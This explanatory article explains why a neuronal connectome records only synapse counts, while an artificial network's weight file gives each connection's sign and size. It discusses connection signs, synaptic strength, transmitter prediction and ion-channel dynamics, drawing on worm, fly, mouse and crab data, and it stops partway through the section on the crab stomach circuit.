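# What neuronal wiring diagrams leave out that artificial network weights specify

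## What a connectome records and what a weight file records

A connectome is a map of a nervous system that shows which neurons connect to which, and usually how many contacts each connection has. Neuroscientists make one by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices, photographing them under an electron microscope and tracing each cell from one picture to the next. An artificial neural network, the kind of program that runs today's chatbots and image classifiers, also consists of connected units. Its developers store every connection in a file as a signed number, called a weight.

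A connectome and a weight file both amount to long lists of pairs with a number beside each pair. In a connectome, the number is a count of the places where one cell contacts another, while in a weight file it is a quantity that a known program multiplies by the first unit's output. This difference bears on whether an AI researcher who can read all of a network's weights is in the same position as a neuroscientist with a complete connectome, or is much closer to understanding the system.

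### Mapping a worm and a fly

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals along thin branches. Where a branch of one neuron meets another neuron, the two may form a chemical synapse. The sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and receptor proteins on the receiving neuron respond by raising its voltage (excitation) or lowering it (inhibition). Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, channels through which current flows directly from one cell to the other.

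Many of these branches are only 50 nanometres across, according to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, and early anatomists with light microscopes could not tell them apart inside a bundle. The first complete map required an electron microscope and a very small animal. For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues cut millimetre-long soil worms into sections about 50 nanometres thick and worked, mostly by hand, from some 8,000 photographic prints. They labelled each cross-section of a branch, repeating the label from print to print until the branch reached a cell body. Then they followed every branch through the sections again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should therefore have appeared twice, once from each partner, and they rechecked any that appeared only once.

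White and colleagues' wiring diagram of the worm contains 302 neurons in 118 classes, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions onto muscle and 600 gap junctions. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, credits it as the first published complete set of any animal's synaptic connections. The diagram combines data from several animals, with one stretch of the body taken from a male, so it does not describe any single worm. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* uses a cleaned-up version of the data, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions among the 279 neurons outside the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

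A synapse appears in these pictures as a swelling full of tiny sacs next to a dark patch of membrane, both in the sending cell. The receiving cell usually has no visible mark. Where two or three cells touch the same site, White and colleagues could not be sure that all of them respond. A connection between two neurons typically has about five synapses, and the largest connection they saw had nineteen.

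WormAtlas' *NEURONAL WIRING* documents a data file for part of the worm's nervous system. The file has five columns: the first neuron, the second neuron, the type of synapse, the animal in which the team saw it, and the number of synapses. The type column distinguishes chemical synapses from gap junctions and senders from receivers, but no column records a synapse's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) or strength.

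The other standard map covers the brain of an adult female fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. A neural network traced the boundaries of the cells in the images, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Another program detected around 130 million synapses, but the team could attach the receiving end of only 44.7% of them to a proofread neuron, because many are on fine twigs that remain detached in the reconstruction. The synapse counts are therefore too low. The program also falsely identifies some synapses, so the team generally treats two neurons as connected only if it finds at least five synapses between them, which leaves about 2.7 million connections. The map includes no gap junctions, because finding them would require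 sharper images.

So even the one number that a connectome does supply is an estimate, and a better one for strong connections than for weak ones.

### The artificial unit

Artificial networks go back to an attempt to describe real ones. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that each neuron could count as a logic device that either turns on or does not, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. A unit in a present-day network keeps the general idea and replaces the logic with arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. For a whole layer of units at once:

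$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per unit and one column per input, $b$ is the list of biases and $y$ is the list of outputs. A common choice of $f$ turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. A positive weight raises the total when its input is active, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

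A weight file holds the weights $W$ and biases $b$ of every layer. The activation function $f$ and the order of the layers are part of the architecture, which is defined in code. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program and the architecture to the machine that runs it.

### One equation for both

A simple way to model a real neuron is to treat the whole cell as a single voltage that drifts towards a level set by its inputs. For neuron $i$, with $j$ running over all the other neurons:

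$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + R_i + \sum_j s_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, N_{ij}\, f(V_j) + \sum_j g_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

- $V_i$ is the neuron's voltage, and $\tau_i$ is its time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage responds. A large $\tau_i$ means a sluggish cell.
- $R_i$ is the resting level, where the voltage settles when nothing comes in.
- $s_{ij}$ is the sign of the connection from $j$ to $i$: +1 if it excites, −1 if it inhibits.
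- $a_{ij}$ is the strength per contact, the effect of one synapse.
- $N_{ij}$ is the synapse count.
- $f(V_j)$ is the release function, which gives the amount of transmitter that neuron $j$ releases at its present voltage.
- $g_{ij}$ is the conductance of any gap junctions between the two cells. Current runs from the higher voltage to the lower, hence the difference $V_j - V_i$.
- $I_i$ is input from outside the network, such as light falling on a photoreceptor.

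Microscopy mainly provides $N_{ij}$. In the worm, it also shows which pairs of cells share a gap junction, and therefore which $g_{ij}$ are above zero, but not how well the junctions conduct.

The artificial unit turns out to be a special case. Suppose that the voltage has settled, so that $dV_i/dt = 0$, and leave out the gap junctions. Write $x_j$ for $f(V_j)$, the output of neuron $j$. The equation then gives $V_i$ directly, and applying $f$ to it gives the output of neuron $i$:

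$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j (s_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, N_{ij})\, x_j + R_i + I_i\Big)$$

This is $f(Wx + b)$ with $W_{ij} = s_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, N_{ij}$ and $b_i = R_i + I_i$. A weight is therefore a product of three quantities, and a connectome gives only one of them, the synapse count $N_{ij}$. For the fly, microscopy has provided about 2.7 million counts, but not the equally many strengths per contact, $a_{ij}$. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that simulations of the fly brain have assumed that strength is proportional to synapse count. This is a reasonable first guess, which gives $a_{ij}$ a single value either across the whole brain or for all synapses between the same two cell types.

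### What else the map lacks

In 2021, with a complete fly map in prospect, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen identified at least 15 areas in which biologists would still need more than the map in *A connectome is not enough*. Several correspond to symbols in the equation. They write that the sign, strength and time constant of a connection remain unknown as long as nobody knows which transmitters the synapse uses and which receptors detect them. The locations and types of gap junctions are also uncertain, because the usual preparation for electron microscopy shows them poorly.

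Other items on the list, including learning and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond), would alter the equation's constants while the animal is alive and moving. In the mushroom body, the fly's centre for memory, learning seems to change the strength of existing synapses without adding or removing any. If that is right, maps made before and after a lesson could have identical synapse counts. The time of day also matters, because some neurons switch between firing in discrete spikes and responding in a graded way over a daily cycle.

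The equation has no symbol for some other items. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, absorb transmitters and modulators. The voltage of the fluid around the neurons varies from place to place, and a neuron's voltage has an effect only relative to it. The list also includes the mechanics of the fly's body, the aerodynamics of its flight, differences between individual flies, and better simulators and theory. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen rate neuromodulators, glia, the rules by which synapses change, and the voltages in the surrounding fluid as poorly understood. They also warn that a single voltage per cell is too crude for the fly's longer neurons, so the equation above would remain an approximation even with every constant filled in.

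There has been some progress on this list since 2021. The map by Dorkenwald and colleagues covers one of the whole brains on it, though not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. It also includes a statistical prediction, based on the microscope images, of the transmitter each neuron releases. Data on the receptors are still missing. White and colleagues had already given the basic warning in 1986, when they wrote that their wiring diagram was unlikely to match the worm's functional connections exactly, partly because some transmitters act over a distance, without a contact that would be visible under a microscope.

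### One wiring diagram, four functions

A circuit of three neurons shows how the quantities missing from a connectome can affect a circuit's behavior. Neuron A makes 10 synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes 5. Each synapse contributes an input with a magnitude of 0.1 when its sender is active, and C fires if its total input exceeds a threshold. When active, A contributes 1.0, and B contributes 0.5 if it excites C or −0.5 if it inhibits C.

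| Effect of B on C | Threshold of C | Only A active | Only B active | Both active | C computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | 0.4 | 1.0, fires | 0.5, fires | 1.5, fires | A or B |
| Excites | 1.2 | 1.0, silent | 0.5, silent | 1.5, fires | A and B |
| Excites | 0.7 | 1.0, fires | 0.5, silent | 1.5, fires | A, whatever B does |
| Inhibits | 0.7 | 1.0, fires | −0.5, silent | 0.5, silent | A and not B |

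A microscopist who mapped these cells would record 10 synapses from A and 5 from B in all four cases. Varying the strength per synapse adds more possibilities. If each of A's synapses is worth 0.05 and each of B's is worth 0.3, and both excite, then A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 1.5. With a threshold of 0.7, C now follows B, the partner with half as many synapses. The computation is therefore underdetermined, meaning that the same record is compatible with several different computations.

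By contrast, an artificial unit's weights and bias, together with $f$, fully determine the function it computes. Let $f$ be a step that outputs 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1.0 and −0.5 with a bias of −0.7 (the threshold with its sign reversed) then give "A and not B". Weights of 1.0 and 0.5 with a bias of −0.4 give "A or B".

The example lets the signs and thresholds take any value, so it doesn't show that a real circuit has that much freedom. Wiring also rules out possibilities, which can be very useful. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie combined the worm's wiring diagram with earlier findings to predict which neurons drive the worm forwards and which drive it backwards when something touches it. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the worms' behaviour matched his predictions. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes this work and also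 quotes a more sceptical neuroscientist, Anthony Movshon of New York University, who held that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Chalfie's success is compatible with this view, because he used the wiring to narrow down the candidates and other evidence to choose among them. Oliver Hobert, who studies the same worm at Columbia University, compares a connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving.

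### Olah's comparison

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists the advantages that make studying artificial networks easier than studying brains. The second is "Not only do you have the connectome, you have the weights!" Olah argues that neuroscientists with a full connectome would still not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In an artificial network, researchers can look up both, along with the rule by which each unit computes its output. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which Olah also worked on, similarly notes that a connectome shows only which weights are non-zero.

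The synapse counts in a connectome carry some information about connection strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect a connection with many synapses to be strong, other things being equal. But two neurons with no synapse between them may still affect each other through a gap junction or a chemical that diffuses between them, so a missing connection in the map does not guarantee a weight of zero.

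Olah's note also moves rather quickly from having the weights to understanding the network, which it describes as possible "in principle" and tricky in practice. Weights together with the right code come close to a full specification, enough to recompute every intermediate state and output for any input, but that doesn't mean a person can understand how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that characterising the trained network takes millions of weights. Someone could have all of those weights and still not know why the network classifies a particular picture as a dog.

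Scheffer and Meinertzhagen use an engineer's test of understanding, which is whether you can predict, without doing the experiment, what will happen if you disable or activate a part. A faithful simulation of a fly would pass. The test is much less informative for an artificial network, because running the weights with one unit switched off is the experiment, and it is usually quick to do. They acknowledge that, for some critics, even a perfect simulation falls short of understanding without a higher-level account of how the system arrives at its results. This objection applies to an artificial network from the start, but it doesn't matter for a fly until somebody has built the simulation.

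Olah asks whether a biological connection excites and how strongly. These questions concern only what the record specifies. For the fly, Dorkenwald and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide whether a connection excites: neurons that release acetylcholine excite, and neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit. For the strength of the connection, they have the synapse count.

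## Whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly

Dorkenwald and colleagues counted glutamate as inhibitory in the fly. Modellers of the worm have usually counted it as excitatory, according to *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* (Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues, 2020). Glutamate has no fixed sign, because whether any transmitter excites or inhibits depends on the receptor it binds to.

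### How a receptor sets the sign

Fast receptors are channels in the membrane of the receiving cell. When a transmitter binds to one, a pore opens and ions (charged atoms) flow through it. The resulting current is

$$I = g\,(E - V)$$

where $V$ is the cell's voltage, $g$ is the conductance of the open channels, and $E$ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the flow through that kind of channel would stop. The current always moves $V$ towards $E$. Take a neuron resting at −60 millivolts. Channels that admit positive ions typically have an $E$ near 0, so opening them raises the voltage and excites the cell. Channels that admit chloride, which is negative, might have an $E$ of −70, so opening them lowers the voltage and inhibits it.

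The reversal potential also depends on the concentration of each ion on either side of the membrane. If the same neuron contained more chloride, $E$ might be −45, and the same chloride channel would excite. This happens in newborn mammals, where GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter in adults, excites many neurons. The size of the effect varies too, since opening chloride channels does not change the voltage of a cell that is already at −70. Models that give each connection a fixed sign and strength leave out these effects, usually because the data are lacking.

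The worm has 62 genes for channel-type receptors to glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA. Fenyves and colleagues list 14 of these receptors as having the opposite of their transmitter's usual effect: six glutamate receptors and six acetylcholine receptors that inhibit, and two GABA receptors that excite. A neuron can therefore excite one partner and inhibit another with the same transmitter. For example, the neuron AIY releases acetylcholine onto both RIB and AIZ, exciting RIB and inhibiting AIZ.

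The SAA neurons in the head of *C. elegans* release acetylcholine, according to WormAtlas' *SAADL, SAADR, SAAVL, SAAVR*, so from the transmitter alone one would expect them to excite all their partners. But Kumar, Sharma and Leifer (2024), in *An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context-dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans*, found that a worm is less likely to back away from a touch during a turn, and that this depends on an inhibitory acetylcholine receptor in a neuron called RIM. They presume that the acetylcholine comes from SAA. OpenWorm's *SAADL*, a page of compiled wiring data, lists connections from one SAA cell to the two RIM cells, with weights of 16 and 11, and to the sensory neuron OLLR, with a weight of 4. These weights measure only the amount of contact, so neither they nor SAA's transmitter can show whether SAA excites or inhibits OLLR.

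Knowing which receptors a cell has may not be enough either. Two taste neurons on opposite sides of the worm's head, ASEL and ASER, both release glutamate onto the neuron AIB. *An Excitatory/Inhibitory Switch From Asymmetric Sensory Neurons Defines Postsynaptic Tuning* showed that glutamate from ASEL inhibits AIB through a chloride channel, while glutamate from ASER excites it through two other receptors. The excitatory synapses are mostly near AIB's cell body, and the inhibitory ones are further out along its branch. Both connections have the same transmitter and receiving cell, so only the location of the receptors tells them apart. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen suspect something similar in T5, a motion-detecting neuron in the fly. It needs different responses at the base and the tip of its input branch, but its main inputs all seem to use acetylcholine.

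A neuron may also send more than one chemical to the same partner. *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* describes both excitatory and inhibitory signals to AIY from AFD, a temperature-sensing neuron in the worm. AFD's glutamate inhibits AIY, but AFD also releases a peptide (a short protein-like molecule) that excites it. Matching the glutamate to its receptor would identify only the inhibition.

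*Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* gives a rough idea of how common neurons with two opposed transmitters might be. It classifies 7,102 neurons from the brains of fly larvae by which genes were active in each. Of these, 361 had active genes for handling both GABA and acetylcholine, which would usually have opposite effects. Another 612 had them for both GABA and glutamate, but glutamate often inhibits in the fly, so many of those pairs may not conflict. An active gene also doesn't prove that the cell releases the transmitter, so these figures are better read as counts of candidates.

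### Predicting signs in the worm

Measuring whether a single synapse excites or inhibits usually requires recording from tiny cells with electrodes, which nobody can do for a whole nervous system. Fenyves and colleagues instead used gene activity, listing which transmitters each worm neuron makes and which receptor genes it has switched on. They then matched the sender's transmitter against the receiver's receptors for 20,589 synapses. They labelled a synapse excitatory if every matching receptor admits positive ions, and inhibitory if every one admits chloride.

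Of the 20,589 synapses, Fenyves and colleagues predicted that 9,070 were excitatory and 2,580 inhibitory. Another 3,413 were "complex", because the receiving cell had matching receptors of both kinds. The rest had no known transmitter or no matching receptor. The reported success rate of 73% counts the complex synapses as predictions, but only 57% of the synapses got a definite sign.

The researchers checked their predictions against 12 connections for which there was experimental evidence. One prediction had the wrong sign, compared with six when they used the transmitter alone. The test is small, but the difference is large and fits their estimate that 30% of the worm's acetylcholine synapses are inhibitory. They mention AIB when discussing complex synapses. Their data show which genes a cell has switched on but not where on the cell the receptors are, so they cannot separate ASEL's effect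 on AIB from ASER's.

Rakowski and Karbowski (2017), in *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, inferred the signs of connections from behaviour. They modelled seven neurons that help control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The 38 connections allow $2^{38}$ possible patterns of signs, or about 270 billion, so they dropped the 12 weakest connections and searched the remaining patterns with an algorithm that imitates natural selection. They looked for the pattern that best reproduced the proportion of time real worms spend moving forwards, both intact and after the removal of various neurons. In the best-fitting pattern, every connection in the search was inhibitory. Fenyves and colleagues agree with this for 70% of the synapses in the circuit but only 53% of the connections, so the signs remain unsettled even for seven neurons.

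Harris, Wytock and Kovács (2022), in *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks*, inferred rules for the effect of each transmitter–receptor pair and used them to add 356 signs to the 1,752 they took as known. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated worm neurons with light and recorded how others responded to measure the sign of one neuron's effect on another. This effect can include signals that bypass the synapses, so its sign is not necessarily that of the synapse between the two cells.

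### Predicting transmitters in the fly

Experiments have identified the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain, and people cannot reliably recognise it in electron-microscope images. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024), Eckstein, Bates and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise it, using image cubes 640 nanometres wide, each centred on a synapse from a neuron with a known transmitter. The network classified each synapse's transmitter as acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine.

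The network correctly identified the neurotransmitter at 87% of individual synapses in neurons excluded from its training data. Eckstein and colleagues then took a majority vote across each neuron's synapses, which raised the accuracy to 94% per neuron. If the errors were independent, a vote among more than 30 synapses would almost never be wrong. The remaining 6% therefore suggests that the network tends to repeat the same error across a cell. For example, it classifies Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the fly's memory centre, as releasing dopamine, when they actually release acetylcholine. It is least accurate for serotonin, correctly identifying only about a third of the known serotonin cell types.

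Eckstein and colleagues also investigated which image features the network used. They trained a second network to turn images of one kind of synapse into images of another, and looked for the smallest change that switched the first network's prediction. Acetylcholine synapses, for example, have a brighter gap between the cells, and glutamate synapses have slightly larger vesicles (the sacs that hold transmitter) than GABA synapses. But a simple classifier that used three of these features to tell acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA apart was only 52% accurate, so most of what the network relies on remains unidentified.

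A vote also assumes that each neuron has only one transmitter, so a cell that releases two still gets a single label. More importantly, even a perfect transmitter prediction would leave the receptor unknown. In the fly, this may not matter much for acetylcholine and GABA, because the usual rule of thumb generally holds. It does matter for glutamate, used by about one in seven central-brain neurons. Glutamate is inhibitory in most reported cases there, but Eckstein and colleagues calculate that around 80% of central-brain neurons have active genes for both the inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one.

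Eckstein and colleagues give an example in which glutamate's effect could reverse the fly's behaviour. A neuron called MBON26, which helps the fly avoid unpleasant smells, connects to a steering neuron both directly and through a cell that probably releases glutamate. If glutamate only inhibits, activating MBON26 on one side of the brain should turn the fly towards that side, but if it only excites, the fly should turn away. They suspect that glutamate does both here, exciting the steering neuron and inhibiting MBON26, which would make the turn away stronger. The ambiguity in the made-up three-neuron circuit, whose wiring diagram allowed four functions, therefore plausibly exists in a real fly too.

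The network also covers none of the fly's about 53 peptide transmitters and hormones. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, a map of the part of the fly's brain that handles vision, applies the same kind of prediction and acknowledges that there is no robust way to detect modulation by peptides.

### What makes a connection strong

Even with the right sign, a connection still needs a size. One can write the average response to a single spike in the sending neuron as a product:

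$$\text{average response} \approx N \times n \times p \times q$$

- $N$ is the synapse count.
- $n$ is the number of release sites per synapse, the places where a vesicle can empty its transmitter.
- $p$ is the release probability, the chance that a given site releases a vesicle when a spike arrives.
- $q$ is the response to one vesicle, which depends heavily on the number of receptors opposite the site.

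The strength per contact is $n \times p \times q$, where $n$ is the number of release sites, $p$ is the release probability and $q$ is the response to one vesicle. The formula assumes that the synapses are alike and that their effects add up, but it shows how misleading a synapse count can be. If a connection has 5 synapses with 2 release sites each, and each vesicle contributes 0.2 millivolts, a release probability of 0.5 gives an average response of 1 millivolt. With the same 5 synapses and a release probability of 0.1, the average is 0.2 millivolts, and about a third of spikes ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$) release nothing.

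Real connections vary at least this much. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings by Markram and colleagues from pairs of connected cells in rat cortex. The response varied 20-fold and depended only weakly on the number of synapses. Markram and colleagues concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from release probability. However, the dye they used to find the cells hid the details of the synapses, so differences in synapse size could also have contributed.

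*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) reports recordings from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex. After recording from each pair, the researchers found every likely contact between the two cells with a light microscope and measured it with an electron microscope. The strength of a synapse rose linearly with its size. Connectomics could therefore use size to estimate strength, since size is visible in the images already used to count synapses. The paper also estimates that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, whereas earlier work in rats had suggested one per synapse.

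According to *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses*, larger synapses tend to have both a higher release probability and more receptors, so $p$ and $q$ would grow together and strength would increase with size. But the mouse recordings came from one class of neuron, pyramidal cells, in one region. To convert size into millivolts elsewhere, a modeller needs the slope of the line relating size to strength, and that slope may change. In *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity*, silencing cultured neurons with a toxin that blocks spikes shifted the line relating synapse size to the number of AMPA receptors (the main fast glutamate receptors). Release probability also varies with temperature and with the calcium in the surrounding fluid, so *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*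 lists both beside each measured strength, but neither can be read from a preserved brain.

The best anatomical proxy for a connection's strength might be its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses rather than its synapse count. Ten synapses make up 20% of the input to a neuron that receives 50, but only 2% of the input to one that receives 500. If neurons with more inputs also need more current to change their voltage, which is plausible for larger cells, the share could predict the effect better than the count. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Relating synaptic connectivity to function based on a full contactome*, compared the two measures in a model of a fly larva's movement circuit. The version based on shares assigned the right roles to individual neurons and outperformed the version based on counts. They also measured the area of the receiving side of each synapse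 to check the model's strengths against real sizes. They have reported this only in a conference abstract, for one circuit, so it is too early to say that shares work better in general.

Silent synapses are an extreme case in which the synapse count does not reflect the connection's strength. They look like synapses, but a spike in the sending cell produces no response when the receiving cell is near its resting voltage. In the best-known kind, the receiving side has NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor that magnesium ions block at rest, but no working AMPA receptors. Such a synapse increases $N$ by one without adding to the strength. If the receiving cell later inserts AMPA receptors, the connection becomes stronger while its synapse count stays the same.

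### Adding molecules to the map

Electron microscopy shows shapes well, but it does not identify particular proteins. Light microscopy can identify them because researchers can attach coloured labels to specific proteins, but its resolution is normally 200 to 300 nanometres at best. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by embedding the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly.

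Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used this to develop LICONN, which expands tissue about 16-fold and gives an effective resolution of roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They stained all the protein in a sample to reveal cell outlines and added antibodies to mark specific molecules. Their largest sample was about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, the volume of a cube a tenth of a millimetre across, and took 6.5 hours to image. They fully proofread a smaller block, 83,825 cubic micrometres of hippocampus, which contained 18,268 stretches of axon (output branch) and 1,643 of dendrite (input branch).

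Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that show directly whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. SHANK2 marks the receiving side of excitatory synapses and gephyrin marks that of inhibitory ones, and they never found both at the same synapse. Of 351 labelled synapses on 11 dendrites from the cortex, 90% were excitatory and 10% inhibitory. They also labelled one part of the NMDA receptor. Because a microscope can separate only a few colours at once, they trained networks to predict the locations of some marker proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. The predictions worked well for excitatory synapses.

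A team led from the research organisation E11 Bio has covered more tissue with a method called PRISM, but only some of the neurons in it. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), the team injected mice with viruses that carry 18 different protein tags. Each infected neuron makes a random combination of tags, which acts as one of up to $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) possible barcodes. If the image has a gap, a program can look for the same barcode on the other side. In about 10 million cubic micrometres of hippocampus, the expected distance that software could trace before making an error was eight times as long with barcodes as with a single label. The team also stained for five synaptic proteins, including part of a GABA receptor, and used them to identify excitatory and inhibitory synapses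 on traced cells. Their announcement, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), describes the work as a pilot study.

Both projects have so far worked in the mouse, where signs were already easier to obtain. In mammalian cortex, an electron microscope can show the band of protein on the receiving side of a synapse, which is usually thick at excitatory synapses and thin at inhibitory ones. The benefit could be greater in worms and flies, where receptors cause more of the uncertainty. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes mapping the molecules of a complete worm with methods of this kind. The existing data on the worm's wiring, genes and neural activity are hard to combine because they come from different animals. A complete molecular map would show which receptors are present, but researchers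 would still have to work out how much current they pass and how often the sending cell releases transmitter.

### Sign and size in a stored weight

In an artificial network, a single number such as −0.37 gives both the sign and the size of a weight, and it stays the same whatever the state of the receiving unit. The connection has no release probability or receptor to identify. A unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, much as the worm neuron AIY excites some neurons and inhibits others, and the file lists each weight separately. Even networks that allow only weights of −1, 0 and 1 specify the sign of every connection.

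A positive weight raises the receiving unit's total only if the sending unit's output is positive, and some activation functions also produce negative outputs. The size of a single weight can also be arbitrary. If a unit uses the common activation function that turns negative totals into zero, a programmer could double its bias and all the weights into it, then halve all the weights out of it, without changing any output of the network. So a large weight does not by itself show that a connection matters much, even though the file gives its exact value.

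## How neurons behave over time, and the electrical junctions between them

Even if a neuroscientist knew the sign and strength of every synapse in a worm, they would still need each neuron's time constant $\tau_i$, resting level $R_i$ and release function $f$ to calculate what its neurons do. These depend mainly on the ion channels in the cell's membrane, and the images used to build a connectome do not show which channels a cell has or how many.

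### From ion channels to τ, R and f

A cell membrane stores electric charge and also leaks it, through channels that stay open. Take a cell with capacitance $C$ (the charge it stores per volt) and two kinds of open channel, with conductances $g_1$ and $g_2$ and reversal potentials $E_1$ and $E_2$. Each kind pulls the voltage towards its own reversal potential:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = g_1(E_1 - V) + g_2(E_2 - V)$$

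Dividing both sides by $g_1 + g_2$ gives the single-voltage equation from earlier, without its inputs, where

$$\tau = \frac{C}{g_1+g_2}, \qquad R = \frac{g_1E_1 + g_2E_2}{g_1+g_2}$$

For example, a cell might have a capacitance of 100 picofarads, 8 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance) of potassium channels that pull its voltage towards −80 millivolts, and 2 nS of other channels that pull it towards 0. The cell rests at −64 millivolts, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Adding another 2 nS of the second kind would raise the resting voltage to about −53 millivolts, much closer to the point where many neurons start to fire. Capacitance grows with membrane area, so a modeller can estimate it from the cell's shape. But the two versions of this cell have the same shape and would look the same in a connectome.

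Many channels also open and close with the voltage, so $\tau$ and $R$ change from moment to moment. Gutierrez and Marder (2014), in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*, use a model neuron with a constant leak and three voltage-dependent channels:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = g_{leak}(-40-V) + g_{Ca}\,m\,(100-V) + g_{K}\,n\,(-80-V) + g_{h}\,h\,(-20-V)$$

Here $m$, $n$ and $h$ are the fractions of calcium channels, potassium channels and "h-channels" that are open. When the voltage rises, calcium channels open immediately and push it up further. Potassium channels open more slowly and pull it back down. The h-channels open when the voltage is low and bring it up again. With suitable conductances, this cycle repeats indefinitely without input. Adding h-channels always makes the cycle faster. Adding calcium channels makes it faster up to a point, then slower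 because the high-voltage phase gets longer.

Different mixtures of ion channels make neurons fire steadily, fire in bursts or stay silent. A single neuron may also have more than one firing pattern. In *Switchable slow cellular conductances determine robustness and tunability of network states*, an input that lowers a model neuron's voltage switches it from steady firing to bursting.

The release function $f$ also differs between cells. A spiking neuron releases most of its transmitter when a spike arrives, so $f$ works almost like a switch. Most worm neurons respond in a graded way, so their output rises more smoothly with voltage.

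In *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) had to supply such properties for 15 worm neurons that control crawling. Recordings from worm neurons suggested a curve with two stable levels of activity, at −0.8 and 1 on their scale, and a tipping point at 0.1. A brief input that pushes a neuron past 0.1 leaves it at the high level after the input ends. Each neuron also has a constant bias. By the model's equation, a bias above about 0.56 removes the low level, so an undisturbed neuron always ends up active. The connectome contains neither the biases nor the time constant, and Morrison and Young fitted both to recordings of neural activity.

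Synapses also change with use, within fractions of a second. Suppose a connection has 10 release sites with one vesicle each, and three spikes arrive before any site can reload. The spikes release 5, 2.5 and 1.25 vesicles on average if the release probability is 0.5, and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 if it is 0.1. At the higher probability, the connection mainly signals that activity has started, while at the lower one it passes on a weak but fairly steady signal. Some synapses instead grow stronger over the first few spikes, because calcium left over from one spike raises the release probability for the next.

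### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

Neuroscientists have studied these effects most thoroughly in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The crab *Cancer borealis* has about 27 of these neurons. Researchers mapped their connections with electrodes decades ago, so they know the signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory) as well as the wiring.

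The pyloric rhythm, one of the circuit's outputs, repeats about every one to two seconds in lobsters. Three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, so the rhythm depends on how the cells behave on their own. A pacemaker neuron, AB, bursts without any input, and gap junctions make the two PD neurons burst with it. Together, AB and PD silence LP and PY, which rebound and fire when the inhibition stops, LP first.

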